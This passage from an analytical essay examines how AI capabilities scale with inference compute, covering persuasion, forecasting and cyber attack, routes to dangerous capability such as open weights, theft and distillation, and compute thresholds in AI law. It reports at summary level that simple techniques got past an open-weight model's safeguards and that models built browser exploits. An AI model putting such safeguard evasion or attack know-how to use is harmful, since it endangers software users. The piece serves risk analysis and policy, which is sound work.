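These experiments did not vary how long a model reasoned before it replied, so they can't show whether longer reasoning would make it more persuasive. They also don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because a person whose answer to a political survey question moves a few points has not acted against their own interests.

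Improving the verifier further would be laborious because people's answers are so noisy. Suppose that opinions after reading a message vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a developer wants to know which of two messages is better by a single point. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), this takes

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 1² ≈ 6,300 people per message

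A research team can afford only a limited number of such comparisons. A company with millions of people already talking to its model could collect the same information as part of its business, which fits Reed's argument that deploying AI widely is a way to improve it.

### Forecasts against experts

Forecasts can be checked perfectly, but only once the outcome is known. Metaculus regularly runs contests between AI forecasting programs (bots) and its professional forecasters on questions that nobody can yet answer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the average score of a team of bots relative to a team of professionals, where zero means they did equally well.

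| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the bots could be anywhere from 6 points ahead to more than 6 behind. Establishing a true gap of one point would take a standard error of about half a point, and so roughly 40 times as many questions. Forecasting is therefore slow to check, even when the only aim is to find out who is better at it.

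Ranked individually, four of the ten Metaculus professionals still beat every bot. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led another Metaculus tournament and bots held five of the top ten places. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

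Some developers say that their systems are already well past human level. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the story. The gain is 57,000-fold, or about 16 doublings. If 65,000 people each bet all their money on every one of 16 fair coin tosses, about one would be expected to win every toss. A trader with real skill would need much less luck, but outsiders hear only from the traders who won.

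These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, since AI has caught up with trained forecasters without clearly passing them. But AI would also match them for a time if it were on its way to making much better forecasts. If chance limits both to about their present level, the bots' scores should stay near zero over the next few seasons. A steady climb above zero would count against the prediction.

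### Noise that thinking cannot remove

The limit itself is easy to calculate. Suppose an event has a true probability p, given everything that anyone could know today, and a forecaster gives it a probability q. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On average,

Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

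A better forecaster can shrink only the first term. If p is 70%, the second term is 0.21. A perfect forecaster will then average 0.21, someone who says 60% will average 0.22, and someone who always says 50%, which takes no thought, will average only 0.25.

Asking a model the same question several times and averaging its forecasts runs into this limit quickly. Each forecast has a shared error, which is the same every time, and a random error that averages out. With n forecasts, the first term becomes

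(shared error)² + (random error)² / n

Take a shared error of 5 percentage points and a typical random error of 10.

| Forecasts averaged | Avoidable part of the score | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.2225 |
| 10 | 0.0035 | 0.2135 |
| 100 | 0.0026 | 0.2126 |
| No limit | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |

In this invented example, the first ten forecasts capture 90% of the possible gain, and the next 90 add very little. Returns would diminish in the same way with different numbers.

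Adding more bots to a team can make its forecasts worse. In Wilson's results, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The weaker bots presumably brought errors that did not cancel out. Choosing which bots to leave out requires a record of questions with known answers, and this data must come from the world because a larger team cannot calculate it.

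Longer reasoning could do better than averaging because it can reduce the shared error, for example by finding a relevant report or noticing a flaw in an argument. Alexander describes AI superforecasters as ordinary leading models inside programs that guide them through a long research process, which makes them slower and more expensive. Developers evidently think the extra work is worthwhile, but the seasonal scores don't isolate its effect, because the models, the programs around them and the amount of inference compute all changed between 2024 and 2026.

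Research can also change p. A forecaster who finds a new opinion poll may move from a true probability of 70% to 90%, which lowers the unavoidable part of the score from 0.21 to 0.09. That gain comes from information, so thinking can produce it only if the answer already follows from what the forecaster knows or can look up.

Even good information is of little use for forecasting events far ahead. Suppose small errors in describing a chaotic system, such as the weather, double every two days, as they might. Measurements ten times as precise then extend the useful forecast by 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6 days, and the next 6.6 days require another tenfold improvement. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in politics and business. They cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, who advises skipping questions that simple rules can answer and questions that nobody can answer,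 and working on those in between. Extra computing should also help most with those in-between questions.

### The four conditions

The evidence places each of these skills differently against the four conditions for a chess-like skill.

| Skill | Verifier | Simulator | Room to improve | Gains from more computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing proteins that bind | Accurate in the laboratory but slow; learned ones are fast but make mistakes | Partial | Large for hard targets, small for easy ones | Higher success with nearly three times the budget, in one loose comparison |
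| Laboratory work by novices | Real results after days or weeks | None in the trial | Very large, as about 94% did not finish | No clear benefit from heavier use of 2025 models |
| Political persuasion | Surveys of thousands of people, or a model trained on them | Only a learned imitation of people's reactions | Unknown | About 1.6 points per tenfold training compute; choosing among 12 replies also helps |
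| Forecasting | Exact, but only after the event | None for most political questions | Limited by chance, by an unknown amount | Averaging soon levels off; the effect of longer reasoning is unclear |

Protein binding is the most like chess, because decades of laboratory data have made it possible to build a fast verifier that is often right. Persuasion could become more like chess for any developer with enough conversations to learn from. Developers can't speed up the verifier in forecasting, but they can test new systems on past questions, provided the models haven't already been exposed to the answers. Novice laboratory work is the least like chess, and beginners may need more than better advice.

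## Who can reach dangerous capability levels

When a capability grows with search and inference compute, anyone who has a model to run can increase that capability by paying for more compute. But companies keep most of the strongest models on their own servers and decide who may use them, so reaching a dangerous level can require a company's permission as well as money.

### Five routes to a capability

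| Route | Computing and money | Data | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model | Tens of thousands of chips for months | Huge amounts of text, plus tasks with verifiers | Usually none in advance, though some laws add duties |
| Rent a closed model | A fee per token | None | The provider's, which it can withdraw |
| Run an open-weight model | Rented or owned chips for each task | None | None once the weights are public |
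| Run a stolen model | The same computing per task as the developer | None | None, but the theft has to succeed |
| Distil a stronger model | Fees for its outputs, plus a smaller training run | The outputs | The provider's, unless the distiller evades its checks |

Training costs by far the most. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold in some laws, would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days if each delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so developers trying to catch up face a rising target. The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has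 gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Renting access to a model costs very little by comparison. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The main obstacle is that the provider can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users.

Open-weight models remove that obstacle. Anyone with the weights can usually train a model to stop refusing, and no one can recall the copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cyber attack or dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

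The largest open-weight models, however, don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.5 terabytes, the memory of about 19 H100 chips. Most users will rent it instead. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). People with only a consumer graphics card have to wait longer. Models small enough for such cards match the best models within a year, according to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

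It is disputed how much of the open-weight developers' progress comes from distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and three US security agencies have repeatedly accused Chinese companies of copying American models this way. Moonshot replied that the advance in Kimi K3 came from its own architecture. The commentary adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is evidence against the claim that all Chinese progress comes from distillation. Distillation could still have contributed a lot, because some copying may have got past the defences and outputs collected earlier would still be usable.

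### When users pay for each task

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the effects of improving AI mainly through more inference compute depend on whether developers use that compute while training a model or users pay for it afterwards.

If training stays at about the level of GPT-5 and users get better results by spending 100 times as much on inference for each task, people who steal a model or download open weights still have to pay for that inference. For anyone using the model widely, this is most of the cost. Theft and open weights therefore matter somewhat less than they would if all the ability came with the weights. A new model also has less immediate effect, because the same chips can run only 1% as many copies at that level of spending.

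*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) argues that a terrorist group with a stolen model would struggle to pay for much output, and that a country that stole a rival's model could still lose to the rival if it had fewer chips. But it also notes that a smaller model that relies on long reasoning is easier to steal because its file is smaller. When the essay appeared, OpenAI's o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 for a single visual puzzle. The argument that cost limits thieves is weaker now that GPT-6.2 Astra can break through AISI's hardest simulated network for a median of $168.

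The argument also depends on how many tasks someone needs. An earlier version of Ord's paper, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rough formula for a model's lifetime computing. Leaving out reinforcement learning and other later training, it is

total computing ≈ N × D + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of tasks and I the tokens used on each. A model like GPT-4 has N of about 10¹² and D of about 10¹³. At 1,000 tokens per task, inference overtakes training only after 10 billion tasks. A popular commercial service can reach that number, but an attacker may need just one task. By this formula, spending 100 billion tokens on that one task would take only 1% as much computing as training the model did. That is nearly as many tokens as OpenAI's agents wrote to solve Navier–Stokes.

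In the first version, Ord concluded that open-weight models would become less dangerous. By October 2025, he had added an exception for people who want very good results on a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. More models would be good enough for these people because they can run a great deal of inference on each task. The exception seems more serious for cyber attack than for biology, because much of the checking in biology has to happen in a laboratory.

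### When developers pay during training

Developers can use a lot of inference compute once and distil the results into a new model, as AlphaGo Zero did with its search. Anyone who then steals or downloads the model's weights also benefits from that earlier compute.

The writer Gwern, commenting on the January essay, argued that generating training data was much of the point of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Each solution it finds can be used to train the next model, with the dead ends removed. A company might then keep its most expensive model private and sell a cheaper successor, distilled from it, that is just as good.

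Ord considers repeated rounds of search and distillation possible but unproven for language models. Improvement might stop early, or continue only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Song and colleagues' models, which checked their own work, improved little after two or three rounds. The process can run much longer with an exact verifier, as it did for AlphaProof. So the skills that improve most with search are probably also the easiest to distil, and high inference prices give the least lasting protection against them.

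### The limits on replacing training

Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, who was a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme, disputes this in a reply that MIRI published in August 2026. The reply doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.

The two sides hardly differ on the exchange rate between training and inference. Forethought's essay uses the rule

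effective powers of ten = powers of ten in training + 0.7 × powers of ten in inference

so 10,000 times more inference adds 2.8 powers of ten, nearly the three that Ord needs. In Ruiloba Portilla's estimate, each power of ten in training is worth 25 times more inference, or 1.4 powers of ten, and 1/1.4 is also about 0.7. If anything, his data favour Ord. One group of models needed 1.6 million tokens for the same science score that models with ten times the training reached with 111,300. That is a factor of 14, not 25. Models with less training also tend to be smaller, which makes each token cheaper.

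Researchers disagree about how far extra inference can make up for less training. Ruiloba Portilla argues from plateaus in his data that if a model stops improving after 100 times more inference, 10,000 times more won't improve its results. Task difficulty also matters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. On a scientific programming test, it gained about five times as many points from the same proportional increase in tokens.

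This evidence comes from published benchmark runs, mostly single attempts at settings that the companies chose. Ruiloba Portilla says it doesn't cover repeated sampling with a filter, the method that works best when a verifier is available. On most of the benchmarks, newer models could also use more tokens before levelling off. The reply is therefore strongest for skills without a good verifier. It has some support even in cyber attack, where GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network that GPT-6 Astra solved every time.

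Ruiloba Portilla finds Ord's point about distillation harder to dismiss. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make training cheapest. That makes them cheaper to run, and so cheaper to use for generating training data.

### Wider access and a moving lead

Better chips and algorithms help everyone. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. Under the access effect, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. Under the performance effect, a given investment buys a better model, so the richest developers move ahead again. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by 2021 frontier developers were no longer aiming for 93%.

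In their model, chips turn an investment i into computing, f_h(i), and algorithms turn that into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Suppose each dollar buys g times as much effective computing every year. A developer with 1/R of the leader's budget then reaches the leader's present level after

delay = log R / log g years

If costs fall fourfold a year, as Ord estimated in early 2025, a group with a tenth of the leader's budget is 20 months behind. The delay stays the same as long as the ratio between the two budgets does, and it grows if the leader raises its spending faster.

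Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first at the richest companies and later almost everywhere. They therefore want governments to watch those companies closely and use the delay to prepare defences, for example by having the best models find software flaws before weaker models can. They add that some fields, perhaps including biotechnology, may favour attackers so strongly that defenders would need more than a better model.

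The leader's advantage disappears when useful performance has a ceiling. This is true of many dangers. For example, someone who wants to break into a particular system only needs a model good enough for that system, though better defences can raise the level required.

### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

Estimates of falling inference costs vary a great deal. Epoch AI puts the fall for a given capability at 5 to 10 times a year. Ruiloba Portilla calculated what it cost to reach given scores on a broad index of benchmarks and found a median fall of 73 times a year. A weighted average of the same data gave 27 times, after he dropped one score level that the very expensive o1 had distorted. The differences matter over a few years. For a task that costs $1 million today:

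| Yearly fall in cost | Time until the task costs $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.3 years |
| 10 times | 3.0 years |
| 27 times | 2.1 years |
| 73 times | 1.6 years |

The slower rates are probably better guides to difficult, unfamiliar work. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, and that models below a certain size may not be able to have strong general abilities. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a high price per task limits a capability to the few who can afford it for years rather than decades.

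### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, so the gap varies with the date of the latest release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

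The gap seems larger for cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, earlier in the year.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
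| Overall, average from January to May 2026 | The best at the time | 4 |
| Short cyber tasks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Simulated network attacks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The second row comes from Epoch AI. The cyber index predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the cyber gap may have narrowed. But public tests may make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. All these figures count from public release, so they leave out models that companies use only internally.

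Defenders have already used a delay of this length. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that within five months an open-weight model could also build complete attacks on its own. In its tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other tests of Z.ai's models also found weak safeguards. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued that nobody could restrict such abilities to well-meaning users any longer.

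### A smaller budget or an older model

AISI's cyber tests allow a rough comparison between an attacker with the newest model and a tenth of the leader's budget per task, and another with the full budget and a model six months older. With 50 million tokens, the best models completed 14-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the length of tasks they could complete grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.65. Cutting the tokens to a tenth therefore divides that length by 10^0.65, or about 4.5.

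The estimate for the older model uses METR's software tests in place of a cyber trend. METR found that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so a model six months older should have a task length shorter by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2.

| Model | Tokens per task | Longest tasks completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | 50 million | 14 hours |
| Newest | 5 million | about 3 hours |
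| Six months older | 50 million | about 4½ hours |
| Six months older | 300 million | about 14 hours, if extra tokens help it equally |

By this estimate, having a six-month-old model is slightly less of a handicap than having a tenth of the budget, and about six times as many tokens would make up for the model's age. The difference between the two handicaps is too small to rely on, since METR measured its trend on other tasks and at a 50% success rate. The last row is also optimistic, because AISI found that older models gain less from large budgets.

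Money is a weak barrier. At AISI's rates, 300 million tokens cost about $140 with GLM-5.2 and $255 with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker with a tenth of the total budget could still give each task the full 50 million tokens by attempting a tenth as many, so a tight budget would limit the number of attacks rather than their difficulty.

Some attacks may be impossible with an older model. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not have solved Zero Energy on any affordable budget, people without access to a better model have to wait for one. GPT-6 Astra, which did solve it, came out in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, an equally capable one would appear around March or April 2027. That date is an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that its past measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the largest recent advances.

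The published curves don't allow the same comparison in other fields. In Moalla and colleagues' experiments with proofs, cutting the budget to a tenth meant solving about ten fewer conjectures out of 100, but they didn't measure how many fewer a six-month-old model would solve.

### Paying once or paying every time

Ord's argument about deployment costs assumes that users pay for the skill each time they use it. Some results need to be found only once and can then be copied for almost nothing. If finding a result costs F, each use costs c, and people use it n times, then

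average cost per use = F / n + c

Once a mathematical proof has been found, reusing it costs almost nothing, so it makes little difference to later readers whether the search cost $100 or several million. A model has to generate a new persuasive conversation for each person, so the cost of each conversation matters more than the one-time cost of the search.

Cyber attacks involve both kinds of cost. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. They spent over $100,000 on preparation and early trials. After that, each successful attack on a new version cost about $1,000 in computing, and they succeeded against all six versions they tried. Similar spending on Google's Chrome browser produced no working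 attack.

The $1,000 therefore understates what a newcomer would have to spend. Across both browsers, six successes cost over $200,000, an average of at least $33,000 each, though someone who copied the finished setup would avoid most of that. A working attack on one version of a browser can be used against everyone who still has that version, so the developer's next update limits the number of victims far more than the inference bill does. The researchers reported an unpublished flaw that the latest attacks relied on, and Firefox's developers fixed it on 27 October.

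Attackers largely have to pay for inference again with each company network they break into, because each has its own layout to explore. High inference costs would limit that kind of attack, at least until prices fell. They offer little protection against an attack that works everywhere, because only one rich or lucky group has to pay to discover it. Distillation can turn a repeated expense into a one-time one, since a developer pays once for the long reasoning and others copy the resulting model.

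### Laws that count training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer has additional duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves some duties for companies with revenue above a set level. A US executive order, since rescinded, also used 10²⁶.

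The compute thresholds in these laws cover more than the initial training on text. According to Ord, the EU Act counts inference that a developer uses to train a model as training compute. California's law, as passed, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after that initial training. Neither threshold includes the inference compute that customers use once the model is finished.

A model below the training-compute threshold can perform like one above it if users run it with enough compute on each task. Regulators may also miss models above the threshold, because the EU's duties begin only when a company places a model on the European market. A company could build a much stronger model and use it internally without outsiders knowing. The threshold can also miss distilled models, which are small models that learn from the outputs of a large one that somebody else trained. Better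 algorithms make any fixed threshold less effective over time. In image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, according to Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ after two and a half years.

If a regulatory compute threshold also counted users' inference compute, the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for another, and the developer couldn't know in advance which rules applied. Forethought's essay points out that such a rule would regulate uses of a model instead of the model itself, which is harder to do.

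Another option is a lower threshold that accounts for inference compute. Suppose a regulator wants to cover every model that could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ operations, and expects some users to spend 100 times the usual inference compute. If 25 times more inference replaces ten times more training, the threshold has to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴. If 14 times is enough, it has to fall to about 2 × 10²⁴. Either threshold would cover many models that pose no unusual danger. Ord suggests applying a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, only to models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning, though by now that probably describes most leading models.

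MIRI's technical governance team has proposed much stricter limits as part of an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also cap post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, at 10²³ operations. The post-training cap addresses distillation most directly because it restricts how much a developer can improve an existing model. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that such thresholds remain useful if regulators adjust them as models gain more from inference compute.

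Regulators could also test what models can do. Ord notes that the EU's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, regardless of its training compute, but that SB 53 gives California no such power. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models also tells developers to take inference compute into account. The tests would need budgets as large as a determined attacker might use on a single task, since a test with a five-hour limit would have missed GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to solve Zero Energy.

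Capability tests don't help with models that regulators never see. For those, Ord favours requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and their near-term plans for improving them. He also sees a case for rules that apply to the whole company, so that its duties would not depend on which models it releases.
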